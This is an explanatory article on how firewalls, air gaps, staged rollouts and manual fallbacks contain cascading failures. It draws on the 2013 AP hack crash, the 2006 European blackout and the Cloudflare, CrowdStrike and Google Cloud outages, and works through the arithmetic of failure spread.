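# Firewalls and air gaps against cascading technological harms: where they work and who decides where they go

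## What are gaps in automated systems, and where did the proposal come from?

A gap in an automated system is a deliberate break, filter or delay that keeps a failure in one part from reaching another. A household circuit breaker is a gap, and so is a backup disk kept unplugged. Engineers have long built gaps into individual machines and networks. A more recent proposal, which comes mainly from a sociologist who studied accidents and a few computer security specialists, is that societies should add gaps to power grids, software, financial markets and other systems that run too fast for people to supervise.

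### A false message and a falling market

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Shares began to fall at once. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, dropped from 14,697 to 14,554 in two minutes. The agency announced that the report was false, and the Dow had fully recovered ten minutes after the message appeared. The S&P 500, a broader index, had briefly lost 0.93 percent, which International Business Times, using a Reuters figure, put at $136.5 billion. That sum is the fall in price multiplied across every share in the index. Investors who kept their shares recovered the loss within minutes, but those who sold near the bottom did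 not. The US Justice Department later blamed the hijacking on a conspiracy involving the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad.

Nobody outside the trading firms knows exactly how the twelve-word message caused the crash. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, traced the start of the selling to a program that searched supposedly trustworthy news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Its sales pushed prices down, which triggered other firms' programs that sell when prices are falling. Some experts in Dawn's report instead thought that human traders briefly stopped buying while they read the message, and that the programs reacted to the pause. Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, thought it difficult to make firm causal claims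 because everything happened so fast and the firms keep their algorithms secret.

On either account, the programs did what their owners had built them to do. Karppi told Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, that people often cite the crash as a system failure, but he regards it as an example of algorithms working as designed.

The episode is a small, quick example of a cascade, a chain in which the failure of one part causes further parts to fail. "Failure" is meant loosely, since the only thing that went wrong in the ordinary sense was the security of a Twitter account. According to a summary on the website Hidden Cove of the theory of accidents described below, a link in the chain may be a component working correctly. *Governing Cascade Failures in Complex Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Ruhl, 2020), a law article, gives the 2008 financial crisis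 as a much larger example of a cascade.

The parts of the market were also tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one affected others directly and quickly, leaving little time to step in. The Associated Press corrected the message within minutes, but that was far too slow for programs that trade in fractions of a second.

Some firms had a gap between reading a tweet and trading on it. Rogow describes traders whose systems first checked dozens of other signals, including where the tweet came from and whether other verified sources had the same news. None of these signals supported the Associated Press tweet, so automatic kill switches stopped the systems from trading, and the firms stayed out of the crash. Each firm had paid for its own check and decided how strict to make it.

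### The kinds of gap

Gaps differ in what they block and in when they block it.

| Kind | What it does | Everyday example | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Leaves no network connection between a system and the outside | A backup disk in a drawer | All the time |
| One-way link | Lets data leave through hardware that physically prevents any from entering | A radio station, which reaches every set in range and hears from none of them | All the time |
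| Firewall | Keeps the connection but passes only what its rules allow | A home router that turns away uninvited connections from the internet | All the time |
| Delay or staged rollout | Holds a change back, or gives it to a small share of users first | A phone update that reaches some handsets days before the rest | At every change |
| Automatic breaker | Halts or disconnects something when a measured value crosses a threshold | The circuit breaker in a house | Only in trouble |
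| Fallback | Does the job another way while the main system is off | Cash, when the card terminal is down | Only in trouble |

An air gap, the most extreme kind, can protect a backup disk from ransomware. Criminals who get into an organisation's network and encrypt its files for ransom will also encrypt any backup the network can reach. According to TechTarget, the organisation can then recover its files from the air-gapped copy.

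A one-way link, or data diode, lets a plant send its readings to head office without letting anyone there, including an intruder, send commands back. Installing one is awkward because many network programs expect a reply before they carry on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance for operators of essential services, warns that a badly deployed diode can drop these "handshakes" and so harm the operation it is meant to protect.

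A firewall's effectiveness depends on its rules. If a trading firm's rule had been to act only on news from established agencies, the false tweet would have passed, since it came from an established agency's real account. Requiring a second source would have stopped it, but would also have delayed the firm's response to every true story.

The table's distinction between permanent gaps and gaps that act only in trouble is not sharp, because an operator can turn one into the other. The Australian guidance distinguishes physical separation, where a vital system shares no equipment with other networks, from isolation, the ability to disconnect that system and keep it running alone. An operator builds the separation in advance and uses the isolation when it has to. In the guidance's example, an imaginary electricity transmission company closes its connections in steps as a threat grows, having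 decided beforehand what will trigger each step. It first cuts remote workers' access to the control systems, then remote access from its own premises, then every link between those systems and the rest of the business. Next it cuts lower-priority links between control systems, its own and other companies', and finally it isolates its vital systems completely.

People have also done this without a plan. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls working at an investment bank in January 2003, when the self-copying program SQL Slammer was disrupting the internet. The bank cut off its internet access for a week while its staff fixed the weakness that Slammer exploited.

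Gaps of this sort let an organisation benefit from its connections on ordinary days, but somebody or something has to notice the trouble in time. Healey's bank had time to decide in a meeting, but the Twitter crash lasted two minutes, so only a gap that was already in place or that acted automatically would have helped.

Unlike the other kinds in the table, fallbacks block nothing. They are included because the other kinds depend on them. Cutting a system off stops the harm that comes through the connection, but it also stops the useful work that relies on it. Baltimore's fallback proved weak in May 2019, when criminals seized most of the city's servers. Ruhl recounts that the city, which had been moving its services from paper to online, moved many of them back to paper and worked slowly for weeks. A month after the attack, just over a third of city employees could use their computers and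 email.

### Where the proposal came from

The vocabulary comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1979 he was asked for a position paper on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where more than half of a reactor's core melted. He followed it with a book, *Normal Accidents*, in 1984. According to *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on his theory, four things failed at the plant. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

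Perrow blamed two properties of the system, complexity and tight coupling. Its parts interacted in ways that no designer had foreseen and no operator could follow at the time. A tightly coupled system, as he described it, lacks things such as room for delay, a choice in the order of steps, more than one method of reaching the goal, and slack in supplies and staff. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everybody can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to find a substitute when a teacher falls ill or to reverse a dean's mistaken decision. Where both properties occur together, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow thought that such accidents, though rare, were inevitable in these systems.

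Trying harder would therefore not be enough. Perrow wanted society to abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. His example of successful loosening was air traffic control, where spacing rules and narrow flight lanes had given everyone more room. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) put the same idea in terms of modules, self-contained units whose failures stay inside them. His example was the American rule that separated commercial from investment banking after the Great Depression and lapsed in 1999.

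Collins notes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, a review of the book, that Perrow did not dwell on reducing coupling, and that it looked difficult in most of the systems he examined. Perrow himself saw two obstacles. The first is that operators choose tight coupling because it is efficient. The second is that tight coupling requires decisions from the top, where somebody can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the fault. He found no way out of that dilemma short of massive and inefficient redesign.

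Perrow wrote about plants, ships and aircraft, and by 2017 the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier was describing household goods in similar terms. His *Click Here to Kill Everyone* begins with an attack in October 2016, in which someone used millions of insecure video recorders, webcams and routers to overwhelm Dyn, a company that provided a critical service to many large websites. The attack took down Twitter, Reddit and Netflix. The owners of the recorders had no reason to care, since their machines still worked, and neither did the manufacturers, who had already been paid. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale, and Schneier concluded that the market would not correct it.

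Most of his remedies were regulatory, including a new government agency. But he also wanted people to think twice about what they connect and computerize, and to start disconnecting some of what they had already connected. His suggestions included devices that communicate only locally, systems that deliberately cannot work with one another, and a requirement that internet devices keep some minimal function when offline. Some of these are in tension with another request in the same essay, that devices from different manufacturers work together as a check on monopoly, because faults can spread through those connections.

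A year later, Dan Geer, another security specialist, gave the most thorough statement of the proposal in *A Rubicon*. He started from the premise that risk comes from dependence. Dependence passes along a chain, so a person who relies on a shop also relies on the shop's bank and the bank's software supplier, usually without knowing it. Stopping a cascade is then like stopping a forest fire, because somebody has to clear ground that the fire has not yet reached. Geer called for "purposeful disconnectedness at critical points" and praised a Senate bill that would have operators run the most critical infrastructure by analog, disconnected means.

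Geer's preferred gap was a manual fallback. He argued that manual methods seldom share a cause of failure with one another, while software systems nearly always do. For the same reason, he thought that spare copies of the same system do not help against an intelligent attacker. His example was cash, which already exists, was paid for long ago, and keeps working when card networks fail. He warned that a country can afford to keep the analog systems it still has, but if it let them all decay, recreating them would cost more than any government could raise. He added that people must use the analog option continuously, and pointed to airline pilots whose manual skills fade when the autopilot does the flying.

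Much of this sounded eccentric in 2018, but less so in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with such tools could work faster than defenders can repair the flaws. On 8 April the writer Robin Sloan published a blog post, *The Galactica option* (Sloan, 2026), which named the old idea after the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an ageing warship survives because its computers are not networked. He reduced the proposal to "just disconnect it" and applied it to refrigerators, electricity substations and his car. He estimated, without giving a basis, that an air gap makes a system about a thousand times more secure, and he conceded that somebody can still carry an infected USB stick inside.

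Steffenson, at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, drew a more careful conclusion from the same news. *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* proposed identifying the functions that must not fail and making their worst failures impossible to trigger digitally, while leaving most systems connected.

Governments had already begun promoting similar measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encouraged critical infrastructure operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while still delivering essential services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced its own programme under the same name on 5 May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), and CISA (2026) issued the joint guidance on isolation with the Australians and other partners on 28 July.

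All these versions of the proposal make three claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false. The first is that gaps work, meaning they stop real cascades without causing too much harm of their own. Sloan's thousandfold figure is a guess about this claim only.

The proposal also assumes that someone can work out where to put the gaps. Geer takes this for granted when he refers to "critical points", but in the same essay he holds that complexity hides dependence and that nobody can estimate how much society depends on digital systems. If he is right, the critical points will be hard to find.

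The remaining claim is that someone has the standing to decide where gaps go. Ruhl observes that walling off part of a system to spare the rest can seriously harm that part, so whoever decides where the gap goes also chooses who bears the harm. Schneier thought that everybody should "somehow" be involved in such decisions.

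## How does a gap stop a small failure from spreading?

A gap stops a cascade by lowering the spread number, R, which is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases, and it also applies to blackouts, computer worms and errors that AI agents pass to one another. If R is below 1, each round of failures is on average smaller than the last, and the cascade dies out. If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until few unbroken parts remain.

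### The arithmetic of cutting links

Suppose each part of a system has eight links along which it can pass on a failure, and a failure crosses each link with probability 0.15. A failed part then causes 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 further failures on average. The next round averages 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 failures, and if the system is large enough, the fiftieth averages about 9,000.

Cutting two links from every part lowers R to 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. Each round of failures is now smaller on average than the last, and the expected total, including the original failure, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Cutting four links lowers R to 0.6 and the expected total to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

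| Links left per part | R | Expected total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | No limit except the size of the system |
| 6 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the last four links prevents only 1.5 failures, and the system loses all the benefits of those connections. A designer who could choose freely would probably stop near the middle of the table. Weakening links can lower R as much as cutting them. If a firewall on each of the original eight links halves the chance that a failure gets through, R is 8 × 0.075 = 0.6, the same as with four links removed.

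*The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) reports a similar jump from containment to collapse in a computer model of 500 power projects waiting to connect to the American grid. The projects share costs, so one project's failure can bring down others. With three links per project, a shock that made 10 percent of the projects fail ended with 11.7 percent failing. With ten links, 15.3 percent failed. With twenty, the same shock could bring down the whole system.

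R is an average, so it does not determine whether any single failure will spread. With R at 1.2, roughly 65 percent of failures in the eight-link example still die out by chance. Two or three contained incidents are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

The arithmetic also assumes that the links are independent, so that a failure crossing one link does not change the chance of a crossing elsewhere, and that the network has no loops, so that a failure never spreads to a part that has already broken. In real networks a part's neighbours often connect to each other, and the true total is then usually smaller than the formula gives. The eight links leave out the one by which the failure arrived, because the part at its other end has already broken. The field's term for this smaller count is the excess degree (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness and resilience of complex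 networks*).

Engineers can estimate R from past failures without knowing how one caused the next. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) presents this as a strength, because the method needs only a fairly small set of records. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to 14 years of records from a large North American electricity company, covering 10,942 automatic line outages. It counts outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and starts a new round within a cascade whenever more than a minute passes between outages. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 percent stopped in the first round, and the estimated R was 0.28.

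The average is low, but R rose from 0.13 in ordinary conditions to 0.55 when bad weather played a part, and 0.7 percent of all cascades reached ten or more outages. The storm figure is the least certain because a storm can knock down several lines separately within an hour, and the method counts them as a single cascade even if none caused another. Earlier work put the share of outages miscounted this way at 4 to 6 percent overall, but Dobson and colleagues expected it to be higher in storms.

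### Contact and overload cascades

Ruhl's survey of the research describes two ways a failure can spread. In a contact cascade, which he calls a structural failure, it passes from neighbour to neighbour like falling dominoes. In an overload cascade, the failed part's load moves to other parts and may break one far from the original fault.

Gaps work best against contact cascades, because whoever runs the system can see where the failure has reached and cut the links just ahead of it. An investment bank did roughly this in 2003, when it disconnected from the internet for a week to escape the SQL Slammer worm.

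Cutting links can backfire if parts rely on their neighbours for support. Some models assume that a part fails only when a large enough share of its neighbours has failed. If that threshold is 30 percent, a part with ten neighbours survives the failure of one, because only 10 percent of them have failed. If its links are cut until it has three neighbours, one failure is 33 percent, and the part fails too. Artime and colleagues explain that in such models large cascades occur easily only between two levels of connectedness. Below the lower level, failures cannot spread, and above the upper one, each part has enough healthy neighbours to keep it working. Cutting links in a densely connected system could therefore move it into the dangerous range.

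Overload is harder to deal with because the load does not disappear when the part carrying it fails. When a power line goes down, its electricity shifts at once to the remaining paths between power stations and customers. The next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away, as Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, so the operator cannot tell where to put a gap just ahead of the failure. Disconnecting a healthy line also pushes its load onto others, so the gap itself may spread the failure.

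On 4 November 2006, a deliberate disconnection in northern Germany started a cascading failure, although nobody was trying to contain a failure at the time. *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the investigation by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes how the operator E.ON Netz switched off the two circuits of a high-voltage line at 21:38 and 21:39 so that a new ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. The shipyard had asked to bring the switch-off forward by three hours, and E.ON Netz told neighbouring operators about the change only that evening, too late for them to reduce the planned flow of power between Germany and the Netherlands.

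More than 600 megawatts moved onto another line, which E.ON Netz ran at one end and its neighbour RWE at the other. Protective equipment would disconnect the line at 3,000 amperes at E.ON Netz's end but at 2,100 at RWE's, and E.ON Netz's staff did not take the lower limit into account. At 22:08 RWE telephoned to ask E.ON Netz to relieve the line urgently. The staff changed the connections inside a substation, expecting this to cut the current by about 80 amperes, but they had not calculated the effect. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and the line disconnected itself. Other lines then tripped across the continent until the grid had split into three areas, and more than 15 million households lost power.

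Cutting off customers reduces the load on a grid, unlike cutting a line. Grid operators call this load shedding, and together with reserve power stations it returned the under-supplied areas to normal frequency within about 20 minutes. Ruhl thinks the operator of an overloaded system may sometimes have no choice but to shut all of it down. But he also cites research in which removing selected parts and links slowed even overload cascades, though choosing which ones to remove is difficult.

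In theory, a network can also block overload without disconnecting anything. *Inhibiting failure spreading in complex networks* (2020) proves this for networks in which the flow along a link is proportional to the difference in value between its two ends, a common approximation for power grids. In the simplest case, every border point on one side has an equally strong link to every border point on the other. If a line then fails on one side, the values at all points on the other side shift by the same amount, so the differences between them and the resulting flows don't change. This kind of gap, which the paper calls a network isolator, may require building more links between the two sides.

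### Why some connection can be safer than none

Connections can help a network by letting it pass excess load to a neighbour. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, asked how much connection is best. In their model, grains of sand represent load and land at random on the parts of a network. When a part holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbours in turn. A small share of the grains vanishes on the way, which keeps the network from filling up.

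The main experiment had two networks of 2,000 parts each. Every part had three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other. The researchers dropped two million grains and recorded how often a cascade toppled more than half of one network. These large cascades became about 70 percent less likely as p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, where roughly one part in thirteen had an outside link. They became more likely again as p rose further.

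The spread number, R, helps to explain the fall. In an isolated network of this kind, R is exactly 1. When p is 0.075, a toppling part topples on average 0.981 others in its own network and 0.019 in the other. The total is still 1, but a little of each cascade now passes to the neighbouring network, which usually absorbs it because most cascades are small. With many more links, diverted load returns more easily, and the neighbour's own large cascades come across. Each new link also adds capacity, so both networks hold more load that can fuel a large cascade.

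This improvement is only local. The largest cascades across the two networks together grew slightly as links were added. When the researchers turned existing internal links into outside ones instead of adding new links, that growth almost vanished, which suggests that the extra load caused it. Small cascades became more common with every link, so an operator who wanted to avoid them would choose isolation. Unequal networks also did best at different levels of connection. When one had three internal links per part and the other four, the weaker network did best with p near 0.05 and the stronger with p near 0.3.

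Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies real power grids. It represents electrical load as sand, which does not obey the laws that govern electric currents or flow from power stations to customers. Building a link costs nothing. Load moves only to adjacent parts, so the model cannot reproduce the distant jumps of a real overload cascade, and no operator intervenes.

Experiments by Korkali and colleagues suggest that those omissions matter. They connected a model of the Polish power grid to a communication network, made 5 percent of the grid's points fail at random, and varied the share of points with a connection. In a simple model where failures spread between the two networks, no connection was best. In two more realistic models, the communication network let a control centre see overloaded lines and reduce the load in time, and full connection was best. When a further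 version assumed that losing communication at a point immediately cut off its power, connection became harmful again. In none of the versions was partial connection best. The researchers joined a grid to a communication network, whereas Brummitt and colleagues had joined two networks that carry load, so the results do not refute the earlier ones. Still, they make it unwise to use 0.075 as a design target.

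Whether a failure spreads through a connection seems to depend mainly on whether the part at the other end needs that connection to keep working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, reaches the same conclusion. Closer coupling between the power and control networks makes them more robust if a power station keeps running when its control unit fails, and weaker if it stops. An engineer can therefore sometimes keep a connection and remove only the dependence on it. Batteries that keep a grid's control system running through a power cut are a gap of this kind.

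### Redundancy, diversity and common-mode failure

Some failures can hit several parts that have no link between them. Geer distinguishes random faults from attacks by intelligent opponents. If a disk has a 1 in 100 chance of wearing out in a given month, two disks that wear out independently have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing that month, which is why engineers use redundancy to protect against mechanical wear. But an attacker who has found a flaw in one copy of a program has found it in every copy, so a second failure is no longer unlikely. Geer concludes that redundancy makes attacks worse and that a backup has to work in a different way from the original, so he prefers manual fallbacks.

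He slightly overstates the harm. A second identical copy leaves the defender no worse off if the attacker wants to stop a service. It does make things worse if the attacker needs to break into only one copy, as when stealing records or sending a false command, because each copy is another way in.

An air gap does not protect identical systems from a fault they share. If a hospital runs two copies of a scheduling system on networks that never touch, a bug that crashes the program on 29 February will crash both at midnight. The gap makes no difference because the fault was on both sides from the start. This is a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a component, supplier or design. The gap would help more against an attacker, who would have to break into each network separately, though the same flaw would work on both. A paper appointment book would survive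 both the bug and the attacker, but work would be slower every day that somebody used it.

Systems can share physical weaknesses as well as software ones. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, studied the exchanges where internet companies pass traffic to one another. Nearly half of the 552 buildings they mapped house more than one exchange, so two exchanges that look independent may share a power supply and its backup. When a site goes down, its traffic moves automatically to others. To see where it would go, the researchers withdrew sites one at a time and in groups on a test network connected to the real internet. Most traffic moved to nearby sites, which in Europe often draw power from the same grid. In a simulated blackout of four metropolitan areas, up to 40 percent of the monitored addresses in one area switched to another of the four, which would also have lost power.

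### What a gap must do to work

A gap has to act before the failure crosses, cover every path, and leave both sides able to function. Permanent gaps, such as air gaps, are already in place when a failure starts. A gap that acts only in trouble needs a trigger faster than the cascade, and the time available can shrink abruptly. In 2006 the German dispatchers had half an hour to relieve the strained line, for instance by changing the output of nearby power stations. Once the line tripped, the continental grid broke apart within 15 seconds, according to Shreedhar and colleagues, and only equipment already set to act could help.

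A forgotten path matters more against an attacker than against random faults. If engineers seal seven of the eight links in the first example, R falls to 0.15, which is ample protection against random faults. But an attacker can keep trying the remaining link, and if each attempt independently has a 0.15 chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts will succeed about 96 percent of the time. Ruhl attributes the limited damage in Baltimore in 2019 to the absence of any path. The city's computers had no connection to those of other governments, so the ransomware that crippled the city spread no further. An infected USB stick or an update from a supplier that both sides use is also a path.

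Whether both sides of a gap keep working depends on what each was getting from the other when it opened. A section of grid that separates from the rest, called an island, must immediately balance its own supply and demand. When the continental European grid split into three areas in 2006, all three kept running. Two were short of power, so they used reserves and cut off customers, while the third had too much. The grid was reconnected in 38 minutes. Italy in 2003 and the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 also separated from the continental grid, and both collapsed. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated the loss of the 5 percent of European substations most central to the grid. This directly cut power to 0.1 percent of the places where internet exchanges operate. After the grid split into islands, between 9 and 52 percent of those places were without power, depending on how many islands could supply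 themselves.

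## Do gaps contain faulty software and settings changes?

A faulty update causes a common-mode failure because the company that made it sends it to every machine, so cutting the links between the machines does not help. A staged rollout can help because it sends a change to a small share of machines first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. This works well against faults that appear quickly. But in several of the largest recent outages, the faulty change went out by a faster route that the company had left open and that bypassed the stages, and in others the fault appeared only after the rollout had finished.

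### How a staged rollout works

A company might send a change to 1 percent of its machines, then to 10 percent, 50 percent and finally all of them, waiting ten minutes between steps. If the change crashes machines within five minutes, the company sees the crashes while only 1 percent have it. If the fault takes 25 minutes to appear, half the machines have the change by then, and if it takes a day, they all do. Longer waits catch slower faults, but they also make the last machines wait longer for every change, including repairs.

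The method also requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic between websites and their visitors, handles roughly 20 percent of the world's web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team must define the measurements that indicate a failure, the pace of the rollout and the steps to take if it fails. New software goes first to the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with non-paying ones. If the measurements turn bad, the system automatically restores the old version. Some teams set strict limits and accept a few unnecessary rollbacks.

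In 2025 only software went through these stages. Settings, the values that control how the software behaves, went through a separate system that reached 90 percent of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. Customers used that system to change their own sites, and Cloudflare's engineers used it to respond to attacks.

### Cloudflare's two outages

On 18 November 2025 one of those fast-moving files broke much of Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to guess whether a visitor is a person or a program, and the model reads a file listing the traits to check. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that an automatic process rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it across the network, because attackers change their tactics quickly. That morning engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file, and the query that built the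 file began to return duplicates. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the software had room for 200. When a list with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed instead of ignoring it, and visitors saw error pages.

The database change was being rolled out gradually. At first only part of the database had it, so every five minutes the process produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part answered. The network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, especially because the company's status page, which ran on someone else's equipment, happened to go down too. Nobody was checking how the database change affected the file, and the file itself was not rolled out in stages.

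Cloudflare later said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but in Prince's timeline about three hours passed between the first customer errors at 11:28 and the main repair at 14:30.

The outage of 5 December began after researchers disclosed a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let strangers run their own programs on a site's server, and the React team gave it a severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed (2025). To block attacks, Cloudflare's engineers began to increase, in stages, the amount of each request that their filter examined. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this second change went through the instant system. The change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of the company's software, and about 28 percent of Cloudflare's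 web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

The engineers had turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. They had used it several times before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule. A kill switch must act everywhere at once to be of much use, so it cannot be rolled out in long stages, and any fault in it reaches everyone. Prince had listed more global kill switches among the remedies in November.

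### The repair

Cloudflare put the repair ahead of all other work and announced on 1 May 2026, in *Code Orange* (2026), that it was complete. The main addition is Snapstone, a system that bundles a settings change into a package, releases it in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if it causes trouble. Cloudflare says this now applies to its internal settings changes "in most cases", so some can presumably still go out everywhere at once.

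The company also reviewed what each service should do when it receives settings it cannot use. There are three possible responses.

| Response | Effect on visitors | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last good settings ("fail stale") | Usually none | Old settings may miss new attacks, and the saved copy may be faulty too |
| Let traffic through unchecked ("fail open") | The site keeps working | An attacker who can break the check gets past it |
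| Block traffic ("fail closed") | The site is down | A fault in one check becomes an outage |

For the bot-detection file, Cloudflare chose to keep the old copy and, if that is missing, to let traffic through. For a login check, blocking is probably better, since letting traffic through would admit anyone. A service can also fail in other ways. In November the older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks a visitor as a bot, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real people.

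As another part of the repair, Cloudflare divides services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, the service that runs customers' programs on its network, now has several copies, one of which handles only free customers. Cloudflare releases changes to that copy first, and to the most critical copies last and more slowly. In one week in April it began more than 50 of these releases. It expects a bad change to break only a small percentage of free customers' traffic before the system reverses it. Free customers therefore get bad changes before paying customers do, which some may find unfair, but they also get security fixes sooner.

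Cloudflare also had to address slow recovery. It protects its internal tools with its own products, so when those products failed, staff could not reach the tools they needed. Customers had the same trouble in November, because the login page for changing their settings relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. The company has since built backup access for staff to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

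Part of the repair caused another outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand on request. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers automated this risky job. The new program was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, and the server treated this as a request for all the customers' addresses. The program then began deleting live ones. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those customers had brought. Everything was restored six hours and seven minutes after the outage began.

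Most customers escaped because the program worked through its list gradually and a person stopped it. No automatic check acted first. Cloudflare now plans an automatic breaker that halts deletions when they come too fast or too broadly. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026), an outside engineer, points out that the company knew it needed faster ways to undo such changes and was already building one, but the risk remained until that work was ready.

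### Has the repair worked?

Cloudflare says it has completed the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. This is the company's own assessment, and it covers only faults it already knows about. A year without a major outage would also be weak evidence that the repairs worked. Prince wrote that no other outage in more than six years had stopped most of the network's core traffic. If such outages happen at random about once every six years, the chance of a year without one is about 85 percent even without repairs.

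The incidents since then are hard to interpret. Tech Times reports that in June 2026 a hardware fault at Cloudflare's Dallas data centre caused errors for 20 minutes and stayed local, because the network sent most traffic to other sites. Rerouting worked, but the fault did not test the new stages for settings. In the same week, a fault in some websites' security certificates came back two days after Cloudflare had fixed it. International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) reports that in September one independent tracker counted 76 Cloudflare outages in 30 days, while the company said it was having no significant disruption. Both could be right, since the tracker counted small faults in single products.

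Independent evidence would start with outsiders measuring how much traffic fails and for how long, using definitions they fix in advance. Some of this evidence exists. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, dates the start of the November failures to about 11:30, which agrees with Prince's timeline. But outside monitors detect only the faults that get past the stages. To judge the stages, an auditor would need Cloudflare's internal records of how many bad changes each stage stopped, how much traffic those changes had reached by then, and how often the system reversed a harmless change.

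A harder test would let an outsider choose faulty settings, release them without warning the engineers, and see how far they spread. Microsoft already runs a version of this test on Azure Front Door, its competitor to Cloudflare's service. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Azure Front Door* that in a January 2026 drill the system halted a deliberately faulty change within about five seconds, with no effect on customers. Microsoft chose the fault and judged the result itself, but it was a test the system could have failed.

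### CrowdStrike and Google Cloud

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 had the same cause as Cloudflare's, a slow route for software and a fast one for data. CrowdStrike's security program, called a sensor, runs deep inside Windows, so an error in it can crash the computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the frequent updates that added new threats for the sensor to look for were not released in stages, and the choice to stay behind did not apply to them.

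At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released one of these updates. It made the sensor check a 21st piece of information when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier updates of this type had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the mismatch had never mattered. This time the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

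Withdrawing the update protected computers that connected later but did not fix those that had already crashed. Releasing updates in stages is therefore more valuable for CrowdStrike than for Cloudflare, which can usually repair its own servers remotely. The fault appeared almost immediately, so a short first stage would have caught it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of those eight million devices and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed.

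CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (August 2024) lists the lack of staged deployment among its findings. Threat updates now go to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, with a wait after each. Customers can choose when and where to install them. The sensor now checks the length of its list before reading it, and CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported the additional stages as finished that month.

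Google's outage of 12 June 2025 is a harder case for staged rollouts, because the faulty software had passed through one. In Google's account, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers added a feature on 29 May to the system that checks customers' requests against usage limits, and released it region by region. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none appeared during the rollout, so the fault did not show. Two weeks later a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it around the world within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks and crashed.

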